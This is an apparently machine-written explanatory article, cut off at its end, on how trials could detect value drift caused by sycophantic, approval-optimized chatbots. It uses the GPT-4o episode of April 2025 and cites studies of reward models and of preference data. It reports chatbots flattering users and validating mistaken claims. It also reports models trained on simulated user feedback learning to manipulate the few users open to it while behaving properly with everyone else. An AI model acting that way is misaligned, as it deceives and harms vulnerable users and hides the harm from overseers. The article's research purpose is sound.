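# Study designs that could detect approval-induced value drift in chatbot users

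## What would count as approval-induced value drift?

Approval-induced value drift is a hypothesised effect of chatbots on their users. *Approval optimization* means training a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or choosing which version to release, using signals that users liked its answers. A possible side effect is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the case does not warrant it. The hypothesis is that months of conversation with a sycophantic chatbot also change the user's values.

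In psychology, *values* are general goals, such as achievement or care for others, whose relative importance to a person guides how they judge choices across situations. *Value drift* is a change in a person's values that builds up with exposure (the amount of sycophantic conversation they have had) and persists after the exposure ends. The drift is approval-induced if it would not have occurred without the developer optimizing the chatbot for approval. A parallel claim concerns *self-concept*, a person's beliefs about their own traits, abilities and worth.

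Suppose Nadia, a hospital accountant, is deciding whether to leave her job and work for herself, and she discusses the decision with a chatbot every day from January to June. In January she would have ranked a secure income well above independence, but by June she ranks independence first. This change counts as approval-induced value drift only if several other conditions are met.

### How approval enters a chatbot

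Approval can enter a model's training during reinforcement learning, the stage that works by reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For a GPT-4o update in April 2025, which the company withdrew within days, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another signal.

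Clicks are rare, so a developer may train a second model to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team used a million examples to build a reward model that estimates the chance of a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving that estimate a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. With real users, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The tone became more cheerful. The version with a weight of 0.3 also began saying goodbye for no reason, apparently because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

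User approval can also influence which version of a chatbot a company releases. In an A/B test before launch, the company gives a candidate version to a small share of its users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the April update was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it had responded well. Such selection can favour sycophancy even if no user feedback enters training, because a developer who makes ten candidates for unrelated reasons and keeps those that users like will tend to keep the agreeable ones. Han and colleagues also proposed using their heart predictor to inform release decisions. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that users later gave.

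Even if Nadia never clicks on anything, other people's clicks have shaped the version she talks to. A developer who removes thumbs data from training but leaves the release test unchanged has therefore not produced a chatbot free of approval optimization.

### From approval to changed values

For Nadia's change to qualify, four claims must hold together:

1. Approval optimization made her chatbot more sycophantic than it would otherwise have been.
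2. She met that sycophancy repeatedly in her own conversations.
3. Meeting it moved her values or her self-concept.
4. The movement persisted after she stopped.

Researchers test the claim about training on models and on preference data, meaning records of which answer people chose. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that matching a user's views is among the features that best predict which answer people prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization turns such a preference into behaviour (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief. Let *p* be the share of answers in which the model would have agreed with it before optimization, and β the strength of the optimization. When β is small, the change in the rate of agreement is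 approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

Sycophancy therefore rises only where agreement earns a higher average reward than correction, and it barely changes where the model was already certain to correct the user. When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scored answer from increasingly large batches raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the rest.

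*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded three datasets of human preferences and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes by users of an open website, and 1.5 among annotators sampled across five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the website's voters favoured the validating answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators leaned slightly against it. So it matters a great deal whose approval a developer uses. The paper also found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. If Nadia's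 chatbot keeps notes on her, some of its flattery may come from those notes, and any change caused by that part of the flattery would not be approval-induced.

Only real conversations can show whether users encounter sycophancy. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour by its chatbot Claude in 38% of personal-guidance conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog in May 2026. These per-conversation rates don't show how much sycophancy one person encounters over six months, which could vary widely between people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to single out those open to manipulation, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average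 across all users would make the models look harmless.

Experimenters test whether sycophancy changes people by having volunteers use more and less sycophantic chatbots. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people guess the rule behind a series of number triples while a chatbot supplied further examples. Among people who used an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received triples chosen without regard to their guess. The unmodified chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The study clearly shows an effect on belief, in sessions with a median length of 5.4 minutes. A comparable change in Nadia would be growing more certain that freelance work will pay, which could happen without her caring any more about independence than before.

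Showing that a change in values persists requires measuring values again after the exposure has ended, which few value researchers have done. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values by various means, none of them chatbots. Most succeeded at least briefly, but only two had longer-term follow-ups, one after four weeks and the other after three months. *Value incoherence precedes value change* warns that such changes "may be short-lived and reversible".

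One good study for each claim would not be enough to prove approval-induced value drift, partly because effects in a real product may be much smaller than those in a trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial compares a chatbot that flatters in 90% of its answers with one that flatters in 10%, and that the groups end up 0.2 apart in effect size *d* (the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation among people). If approval optimization in a real product raises flattery from 20% to 28%, and effects grow in proportion, the drift it causes is 0.02, which hardly any trial could detect. The separate claims may also be true of different people. Han and colleagues found that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. If approval optimization mostly changes what users of that kind hear, but other people are the ones whose values move easily,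 each claim could be true on average without approval optimization causing value drift.

A test of the whole chain, from approval optimization to changes in users' values, would compare chatbot versions that differ in how much they were optimized for approval. People would use them for months in their own affairs, and researchers would measure their values before, at the end, and again after a *washout*, a period without exposure. Most designs cover only part of this chain. Benchmarks and preference data provide evidence only about the model, and conversation logs add what users encountered but not whether their values changed. A trial that instructs one chatbot to flatter users can test the effects of sycophancy, but not whether approval optimization produces it.

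### Changes that resemble value drift

Shalom Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, distinguishes ten broad values, among them security, self-direction, achievement and benevolence. Two of the features he ascribes to them matter most here. Values apply across situations, whereas attitudes refer to particular actions or objects, and each person ranks values by importance. Some values conflict with each other. For example, an act that serves self-direction will often work against security.

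If Nadia now thinks that her hospital is badly run, or that freelance accountants earn more than she had assumed, she has changed an opinion. A change in her values would show up in matters she never discussed with the chatbot, such as what she looks for in a flat or how she advises a brother choosing between a pension and a sabbatical.

A temporary change in what matters to someone can also be mistaken for drift. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes value traits, what matters to a person in general, from value states, what matters at one moment in one context. To measure states, the researchers asked people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. A conversation about freedom can raise the state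 without changing the trait. Russo and colleagues explain that a cue activates a value through its links in memory, so a person who answers a questionnaire right away rates that value higher than she otherwise would have. Passing moods also distort answers. Nadia's answers on the evening after a row with her manager are poor evidence of anything lasting, and researchers would do better to question her on several ordinary days, outside the chat.

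Values also change without any chatbot. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year study of Dutch adults, lists as causes societal events such as war or economic crisis, the physical decline of ageing, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. With age, people tend to care more about security, tradition and the welfare of others, and less about novelty and personal success. Six months of ageing will not change Nadia's values much, but giving up her job might. Suppose that flattery leads her to resign in April, and that she then comes to prize independence as a freelancer. By the definition above, that change still counts as approval-induced, since with a different chatbot she would have stayed. But it came about through her resignation and may have little to do with what she read from the chatbot afterwards. A study that records such events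 can distinguish this indirect effect from a direct effect of the chatbot's messages.

A change that she reaches through reasoning is harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot asks what she will wish at sixty that she had done, and after weeks of thought she concludes that she had overrated security. Her values have changed, perhaps permanently, but she was moved by a consideration she would accept from anyone who explained it, and a chatbot without approval optimization could have raised it just as well. The case is different if she values independence because a chatbot has called her brave every morning since January, and would reject that as a reason if someone pointed it out. Both kinds of change can produce the same questionnaire answers, so researchers also have to read the conversations and ask her for her reasons. Whether either change is bad for her is a separate question.

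A user's self-concept can change even if their values don't. Nadia may finish June with the same priorities but a new conviction that she is an unusually gifted businesswoman. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, expect the main effect to be on self-concept. They argue that flattery between people often has witnesses, who may roll their eyes, while a chatbot usually flatters in private, with nobody there to correct it. Their argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it is a good reason to measure both self-concept and values.

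### The comparison that defines the effect

Approval-induced value drift is the difference between a person's values after using an approval-optimized chatbot and what they would have been after using a comparable chatbot for the same period. The comparable chatbot is equally capable and informed, but nobody has optimized it for approval. Suppose researchers score how far Nadia puts independence above security, and her score rises by 0.5 points between January and June while she uses the approval-optimized chatbot. That rise includes any change that would have happened anyway, and any that a competent chatbot would have caused by helping her think. If her score would have risen by 0.3 points with the comparable chatbot, the approval-induced part is 0.2. A comparison with no chatbot would instead measure the overall effect of using one.

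Nobody can observe that 0.2, because Nadia lives through January to June only once, with one of the two models, and her score under the other remains unknown. Giving her the second model from July does not help, because by then she has already used the first.

A randomized trial gets around this problem for groups. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 people who face a decision like hers and randomly assign each of them to one of two *arms*, the groups that a trial compares. Restlessness, savings and age cannot influence the assignment, so in a large trial the arms start out nearly alike, even on traits no one measured. Each arm's average outcome therefore estimates what the other arm's average would have been if the assignments had been swapped. The average of the individual effects equals the difference between the two averages, so subtracting one arm's mean from the other's estimates the average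 effect, but it does not reveal the effect on Nadia.

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the three versions and compared the rate of hearts over at least a million prompts per arm. The rate was 0.1% for the baseline and 0.128% for the version with the most weight on approval, a difference too large to attribute to chance. By design, the arms differed only in the weight on approval. A study of approval-induced value drift needs the same design but would measure users' values instead of hearts. The heart-trained versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so if users' values had diverged, sycophancy would have been one of several possible causes. The researchers would have had to measure sycophancy in each arm before attributing the divergence to it.

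Averages are more likely to hide the effects of sycophancy than those of most treatments, because a sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user already leans towards. If Nadia leans towards independence and a colleague who would rather stay leans towards security, the chatbot may nudge each of them further that way, and the two shifts would cancel out in the arm's average. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study of English police trainees in which a similar pattern appeared without chatbots. The results suggested that people who already hold a value dear are more likely to develop it further after an intervention aimed at it. A trial therefore has to record each person's leaning at the start and test whether people moved further in that direction than their counterparts in the other arm.

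When researchers cannot assign chatbots at random, they can follow a *panel*, a group of people they survey repeatedly over months or years. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out that a single survey cannot separate the effects of age, generation and life events, because a sixty-year-old differs from a thirty-year-old in all three. A panel compares each person's answers with her earlier ones, which shows who changed, when, and how fast values change in ordinary life. It does not show how Nadia's values would have changed with another chatbot. She chose this one, and she opened it every day because she was already thinking of leaving. A panel could therefore find that heavy users' values change faster than light users' even if the conversations had no effect on anyone.

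## Why was the four-day GPT-4o update too short, and how long would be enough?

In late April 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a markedly more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, its default model at the time, and withdrew it within days. Because users had not chosen the update, it avoided the self-selection that makes panels hard to interpret. It still could not have worked as an experiment on approval-induced value drift, because it was very short and had other faults that would have remained even if it had lasted a year.

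### The length of the exposure

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, to soften the behaviour quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday 29 April.

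The usual figure of four days covers the time from the completed rollout to the end of the rollback, but nearly everyone had the update at full strength for less time than that. A user who received it at the very start had it for about three and a half days before a prompt change softened it, and one who received it late on Friday had it for little more than two. Paying users kept the update slightly longer than others, but it had already been softened by then.

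Even these figures overstate the exposure, because people do not talk to a chatbot all day and two of the days fell on a weekend. If Nadia, who uses ChatGPT daily, received the full-strength version on Friday morning, she would have had three conversations with it. A colleague who uses ChatGPT only at work would have had one.

### What OpenAI's test before launch recorded

The A/B test that preceded the release was a better experiment than the release itself, because different users had different versions at the same time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the test. Engineers made many candidate versions and gave some users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did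 best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In its A/B tests, OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, none of which measure users' values or self-concept. Its launch process also had no specific evaluation for sycophancy, and the company later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal the problem in enough detail. Its account of the GPT-4o test omits the duration and the number of participants.

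Thumbs ratings and preferences record how somebody reacts to an answer. Return visits are more useful to a drift study, but only as a measure of exposure. If users of HH came back more often, they read more answers as well as more flattery per answer, so a comparison with another version would combine both differences. Return visits also don't show whether users have come to care more about achievement or less about other people. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first detailed statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

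OpenAI could have turned this test into the start of a drift study by giving a random sample of the participants a values questionnaire before they received their versions, keeping them on those versions for months, and then repeating the questionnaire. But it released HH to everyone, which ended the comparison.

### How many people a short study needs

A change that has had little time to build up is small, and detecting a small change takes many participants. Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of finding an effect of the assumed size if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

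Suppose two arms have *n* people each. If scores vary equally in both, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard error of √(2/*n*), in units of the standard deviation among people. For a result to pass the 5% threshold, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.80 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

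people per arm ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people.

Applying this to April 2025 requires assumptions about how large the effect of sycophancy is and how it accumulates. Suppose that 21 days of exposure move a value by *d* = 0.20, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. This figure and the two patterns of growth that follow are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic.

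In a linear model every day adds the same amount, so that after *t* days the effect is 0.20 × *t*/21. In a levelling-off model the early days count for most, and the effect approaches a ceiling of 0.20:

*d*(*t*) = 0.20 × (1 − e^(−*t*/7)).

The 7 is the time constant in days. Every 7 days, the effect covers about 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling.

| Days of exposure | *d*, linear | People per arm | *d*, levelling off | People per arm |
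|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.029 | 19,200 | 0.070 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 10,800 | 0.087 | 2,100 |
| 7 | 0.067 | 3,500 | 0.126 | 980 |
| 21 | 0.200 | 392 | 0.190 | 435 |

A four-day study would need about 28 times as many people as a 21-day study if the effect grows linearly, and about five times as many if it levels off. The effect could also start slowly, for instance because people need time to trust the chatbot. If it grew with the square of time and still reached 0.20 on day 21, it would be 0.007 on day four, and each arm would need about 298,000 people.

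ChatGPT had enough users for any of these sample sizes. According to OpenAI, it had 500 million weekly users at the time, so two arms of 10,800 would have required about one user in 23,000. Even if only 1% of those invited had completed the questionnaires, OpenAI would have had to invite just over two million people.

However, a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. Suppose that flattered users are slightly more willing to answer a questionnaire, and that those who answer it care slightly more about achievement than those who don't. Suppose this creates a false difference of 0.04 between the arms. That error is a fifth of the true effect in the 21-day study, but under the linear model it is as large as the true effect in the four-day study. Recruiting ten million people would not reduce it. This is a good reason to lengthen a study even when participants cost nothing.

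### What more users could not have supplied

To find out whether users' values changed in April, a researcher would have needed to measure those values before the update. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users were already exposed to it by the time outside researchers knew there was something to study.

A baseline would also have reduced the number of people needed, because each person's earlier score predicts part of their later one, and only the unpredicted part counts as noise. If the two scores correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, a study of a Dutch panel over 11 years, cites an average correlation of 0.75 between value measurements six weeks apart. With that correlation, the 10,800 people per arm would fall to about 4,700, and the 392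 to about 170.

Besides a baseline, the researcher would have needed recorded values for people who kept the old version during the same days, because values and moods may shift over a weekend for other reasons. Hardly anyone still had the old version after Friday. Free users lost the update some hours before paying users did, but a few hours is too short for a good comparison, and people who pay for ChatGPT differ from people who don't. Users of rival chatbots might have served as a rough comparison group if somebody had surveyed them and ChatGPT users beforehand.

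Even a perfect comparison group would have left the cause uncertain, because the update changed several things at once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April list changes to when the model saved memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and more proactive guiding of conversations. OpenAI later said that several of the changes, including the new reward for thumbs-up clicks, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. A user who became more ambitious that weekend might have been responding to the praise, or to a chatbot that had started proposing next steps.

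Publicity also made the update hard to study. The Decoder reported that on the day of the release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for laying on flattery. Complaints spread at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount how one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. Someone who knows that the chatbot calls everybody a genius has reason to discount its praise, unlike a user who gets milder flattery for months and never hears about it. Other users may have stopped using the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that many users found the flattery so excessive that the model became unusable. People surveyed that week could also have easily guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

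Finally, answers given during the episode could not have shown whether a change was drift or a momentary response. Questionnaire ratings can respond to very brief treatments. Russo and colleagues reviewed a 30-minute intervention that aimed to make people care more about others. Participants read evidence that people are more benevolent than is commonly thought, ticked off kind acts on a checklist, described a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. They rated their values before and after. A shift found on 27 April might have been a response of this kind and disappeared by mid-May. Only a measurement after a washout could have distinguished it from drift, and the rollback did not provide one.

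### Agreeable versions before and after the update

One might object that users were exposed for much longer than four days, because GPT-4o was agreeable before 25 April and remained so after the rollback. The update would then be only the peak of months of exposure. It would be wrong to calculate, as above, as if users had never met a sycophantic chatbot before, and the episode would be stronger evidence than that calculation suggests.

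The facts behind the objection are correct. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, and in its August 2024 release note it recommended one of them mainly because "ChatGPT users tend to prefer" it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Altman and other executives received a stream of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was also among those Altman described as too sycophantic.

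There are also signs that users' relationship with the chatbot was changing well before April 2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for mental-health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. A monitoring method developed in the study would have detected the increase by October 2024. This evidence is only suggestive, because Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population, people post what they think is worth posting, and the study did not include a formal causal analysis. Attachment to a chatbot is also not a value. Still, the posts make it hard to argue that the change in users' relationship with ChatGPT began with the update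 on 25 April.

However, the longer exposure makes the April episode less informative. If people had already used an agreeable version for months, the update added only the difference between that version and HH. Under the levelling-off model, if the late-March version had already moved its users by 0.12 and HH would eventually have moved them by 0.20, four days of HH would have brought them to about 0.155. Detecting that gain of 0.035 over people who stayed on the March version would take about 12,900 people per arm, compared with 2,100 if participants had no earlier exposure. The return to the March version also could not serve as a washout, because that version was a milder form of the same treatment.

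The full period in which GPT-4o was available may well have been long enough to change users' values, but there was no comparable group without the exposure. Everyone on the default model moved from one version to the next at about the same time, so a change in their values would have been hard to distinguish from the effects of other events in those months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default and, after protests, brought GPT-4o back for paying users. This created groups with different exposure, but the users who paid and switched back did so because they were attached to GPT-4o, which reintroduces the self-selection problem that the April release had avoided.

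### How fast values change without a chatbot

A change of 0.20 standard deviations in three weeks would be much faster than the average changes in the 11-year Dutch study, which followed 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70 who rated the importance of various goals in their lives. The fastest average within-person change was in universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature), which rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year. At that rate, a shift of 0.20 would take between nine and ten years. Stimulation and achievement fell by 0.015 a year, and benevolence and self-direction showed no reliable change.

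The assumed effect is therefore small by the conventions of psychology but very large compared with how much adults' values ordinarily change, and a careful planner would allow for a smaller one. If the effect after 21 days were 0.05, which is still more than two years of average change in universalism, a 21-day study would need about 6,300 people per arm. Under the linear model, a four-day study would need about 173,000 per arm.

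The average can change slowly even while individuals move in opposite directions, so researchers also check whether people keep their rank relative to one another. They do this by correlating the scores from two dates, where a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their rank. In the 12-year Dutch panel of 1,599 people, the average correlation was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, 0.53 between 2014 and 2017, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. If people had been moving steadily apart, their ranks should have changed much more over three years than over one. The correlations were the same, which suggests that much of the apparent change within a year comes from imprecise measurement or from swings that later reverse. Similarly, in the larger Dutch study, roughly half of the variation in scores was within people rather than between them, but steady individual trends explained only about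 1–2% of it.

Other studies also generally find that values change slowly, though their figures vary with the questionnaire. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times at four-year intervals and found average correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). Those are higher than the Dutch panel's correlations over a single year, even though young adults' values are usually less stable. *Intra individual value change in adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, describes moderate to high stability even through potentially life-changing transitions. At the low end, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites an Australian study in which the correlation over two years was 0.58 for self-direction and only 0.26 for power.

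Participants' age also matters. In the 12-year panel, the correlation between the first and last surveys averaged 0.34 among Millennials, who were about 21 at the start, and 0.47 among baby boomers. A trial that recruits students might therefore find an effect that would take longer to appear in fifty-year-olds, or would not appear in them at all.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* calls even three years a relatively short period for measuring change within people. It is referring to change that nobody is trying to cause, in people who have no comparison group. A randomized trial does not necessarily have to last longer than that, because ordinary change cancels out when the arms are compared. But since values normally change slowly, a shift in three weeks as large as a normal decade's would most likely be a temporary response or a measurement fault, and a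 study has to run long enough to exclude both.

### A long enough study

Measuring values only at the start and on day 21 would not show how the change builds up, because the linear and levelling-off models predict nearly the same change by day 21, 0.20 and 0.19. Their predictions differ by 0.06 on day seven, but the standard error with 392 people per arm is 0.07, so a trial of that size could hardly distinguish them then either. By the end of twelve weeks, the linear model predicts 0.80 and the levelling-off model 0.20, a gap of more than eight standard errors. A change of 0.80 is hardly believable, which is a reason to expect some levelling off. But how soon the change levels off matters greatly for someone who uses a chatbot for years, and only repeated measurements during a long exposure can show that.

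A washout is just as necessary, because two different processes could produce the same levelling-off curve during exposure. The effect might accumulate until people settle on a new ranking of their values, which they then keep. Or each day's conversation might add a small amount to the effect while a seventh of the accumulated total fades daily, so that the total stops growing once the daily loss equals the daily gain. The two processes can be distinguished only after exposure stops. In the first, the difference of 0.20 remains, while in the second it falls to 0.07 after one week, 0.03 after two and below 0.01 after four. Only the lasting change is value drift as defined here. With a time constant of seven days, a four-week washout would be enough to distinguish them, but nobody knows the real time constant. If it were a month, the washout would have to last about four months.

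The washout also affects how many people a study needs. If half of an effect of 0.20 persists, researchers have to detect 0.10 at the last measurement, which takes 1,570 people per arm instead of the 392 needed for the full effect. Adjusting for a baseline measurement lowers this to about 690 if early and late scores correlate at 0.75. The correlation will probably be lower over half a year. At 0.56, the average that the 11-year Dutch study cites for gaps of one to two years, the study needs about 1,080 people per arm.

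How long is enough also depends on how sycophancy might change values. Batista and Griffiths found that a chatbot can inflate people's confidence in a belief within minutes, so opinions could shift early and values follow. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025), which tracked values alongside attitudes to subjects such as marriage and income equality, found that both changed gradually and that values generally seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse. If that holds for chatbot users, changed opinions will alter values slowly and weakly. Change through a decision such as Nadia's resignation is slower still, since she might need a year of freelance work before her priorities adapted.

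No study of values establishes a minimum duration. A defensible plan would have twelve weeks of exposure, with two measurements before it starts and others after three, six and twelve weeks. A washout of at least twelve weeks would follow, with measurements after four weeks and at the end. The two measurements before exposure would show how much scores vary without it. The final one would come as late as the longest follow-up in Russo and colleagues' review, which was three months. Another questionnaire a year after the start could detect changes that came about through jobs, moves and separations. A shorter trial could still detect a quick response. Finding none in three weeks would make large early effects unlikely, but it would leave slow drift untested.

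Researchers could not carry out this plan with people using ordinary ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's notes list updates to GPT-4o on 20 November 2024 and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. The intervals between them were 70, 57 and 29 days, all shorter than twelve weeks. Researchers would need the developer to agree to keep the trial's versions fixed, or they would have to run a model themselves.

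## How can a change in values be measured?

A drift study needs a score that changes when a person's values change and otherwise stays the same. Many researchers get such scores from questionnaires that Shalom Schwartz based on his theory of basic values.

### The circle of values

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, derives values from three things everyone has to deal with: their biological needs, coordination with others, and the welfare and survival of their group. He therefore expects people in all cultures to recognise much the same values. He arranges the values in a circle. Values that a single action can serve, such as novelty and independence, are close together, while conflicting values, such as independence and security, are on opposite sides.

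Neighbouring values shade into each other, so researchers can cut the circle into as many slices as they need. Schwartz began with ten values, and later research found that people can distinguish about 19. For broader questions he combines them into four groups:

- **Openness to change (OC):** independent thought and action, novelty and, in most scoring, pleasure.
- **Self-enhancement (SE):** achievement and power.
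- **Conservation (CO):** security, conformity and tradition.
- **Self-transcendence (ST):** care for the people close to one, and concern for all people and for nature.

Openness and self-enhancement concern outcomes for oneself, while conservation and self-transcendence concern outcomes for others and the group. Two of the 19 values, humility and "face" (maintaining one's public image), fall on the borders between these categories.

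Researchers can also use the circle to check a result. Anything that correlates with one value tends to correlate less with values farther from it around the circle. Religiosity, for example, is most closely related to tradition and least to hedonism. So if flattery made people care more about achievement, we would expect them to care a little more about power too, and less about other people. If achievement rose but the neighbouring values did not change, a researcher should first suspect the wording of the achievement questions.

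Schwartz measures all 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents mark how much they resemble that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Most finish in four to eight minutes. Schwartz prefers portraits to abstract terms such as "equality" because people can recognise their values in a comparison even if they have never put them into words. The questionnaire also works well outside Western countries. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it consistently measured the 19 values among 9,590 Chinese respondents.

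The portraits mention no particular setting, such as work or family. Researchers can specify one in the instructions, but a drift study needs the general version because values apply across situations. The portraits measure what Nadia wants, so researchers would need a separate measure of self-concept to learn how talented she believes she is.

### Why priorities matter more than ratings

People tend to rate most values as at least somewhat important, and some give higher ratings overall than others. A person who marks 5 for every portrait and one who marks 3 for every portrait have the same priorities. Schwartz therefore recommends *centring*, which means subtracting a person's average rating across all items from each of that person's scores. His manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses need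 centred scores.

For the balance between personal and social values, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, combined the four groups into one number:

(4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

Each pair of letters stands for a person's average rating of the portraits in that group. Each multiplier is the number of narrow values in the group, leaving out face and humility. A positive result means that the person gives more weight to personal values, a negative result means more weight to social values, and zero means equal weight.

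Suppose that in January Nadia's averages are OC 4.5, SE 3.5, CO 4.0 and ST 5.0. Her personal average is (18 + 10.5) / 7 = 4.07 and her social average is (20 + 25) / 10 = 4.50, so she scores −0.43.

In June she might rate everything 0.3 higher, perhaps because she is in a better mood. Both averages rise by 0.3, so her score stays at −0.43. A researcher who looked only at her raw ratings for achievement and power would conclude that success had become more important to her, even though her ratings for everything else had risen by the same amount. If instead only her self-enhancement average rises, by 1.0 to 4.5, her personal average becomes 4.50 and her score rises to 0, which reflects a change in priorities.

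A value's relative score can also mislead when other values change. When three of the 19 values rise by one point, the average across all 19 rises by 3/19, or 0.16. Nadia's centred score for self-transcendence then falls by 0.16, even though she rates concern for others exactly as before. It would be wrong to report that the chatbot had made her less caring, so a study should publish the raw averages next to the relative scores.

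Changes can also cancel out in the single number. If Nadia's openness rose by 0.75 and her self-enhancement fell by 1.0, the number would stay the same (4 × 0.75 = 3 × 1.0). Researchers should therefore report all four groups of values. If they expect a particular change, such as independence overtaking security, they should compare those two values directly.

### A shift that faded within minutes

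Rahman and colleagues studied whether a chatbot can unintentionally change people's priorities. In their study, 200 adults in the United States completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and completed a third of the PVQ-RR, with one portrait per value. All the dilemmas set personal interests against social ones. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live.

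The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help participants think, but not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The fourth group read a fixed, AI-written restatement of the considerations already in the dilemma.

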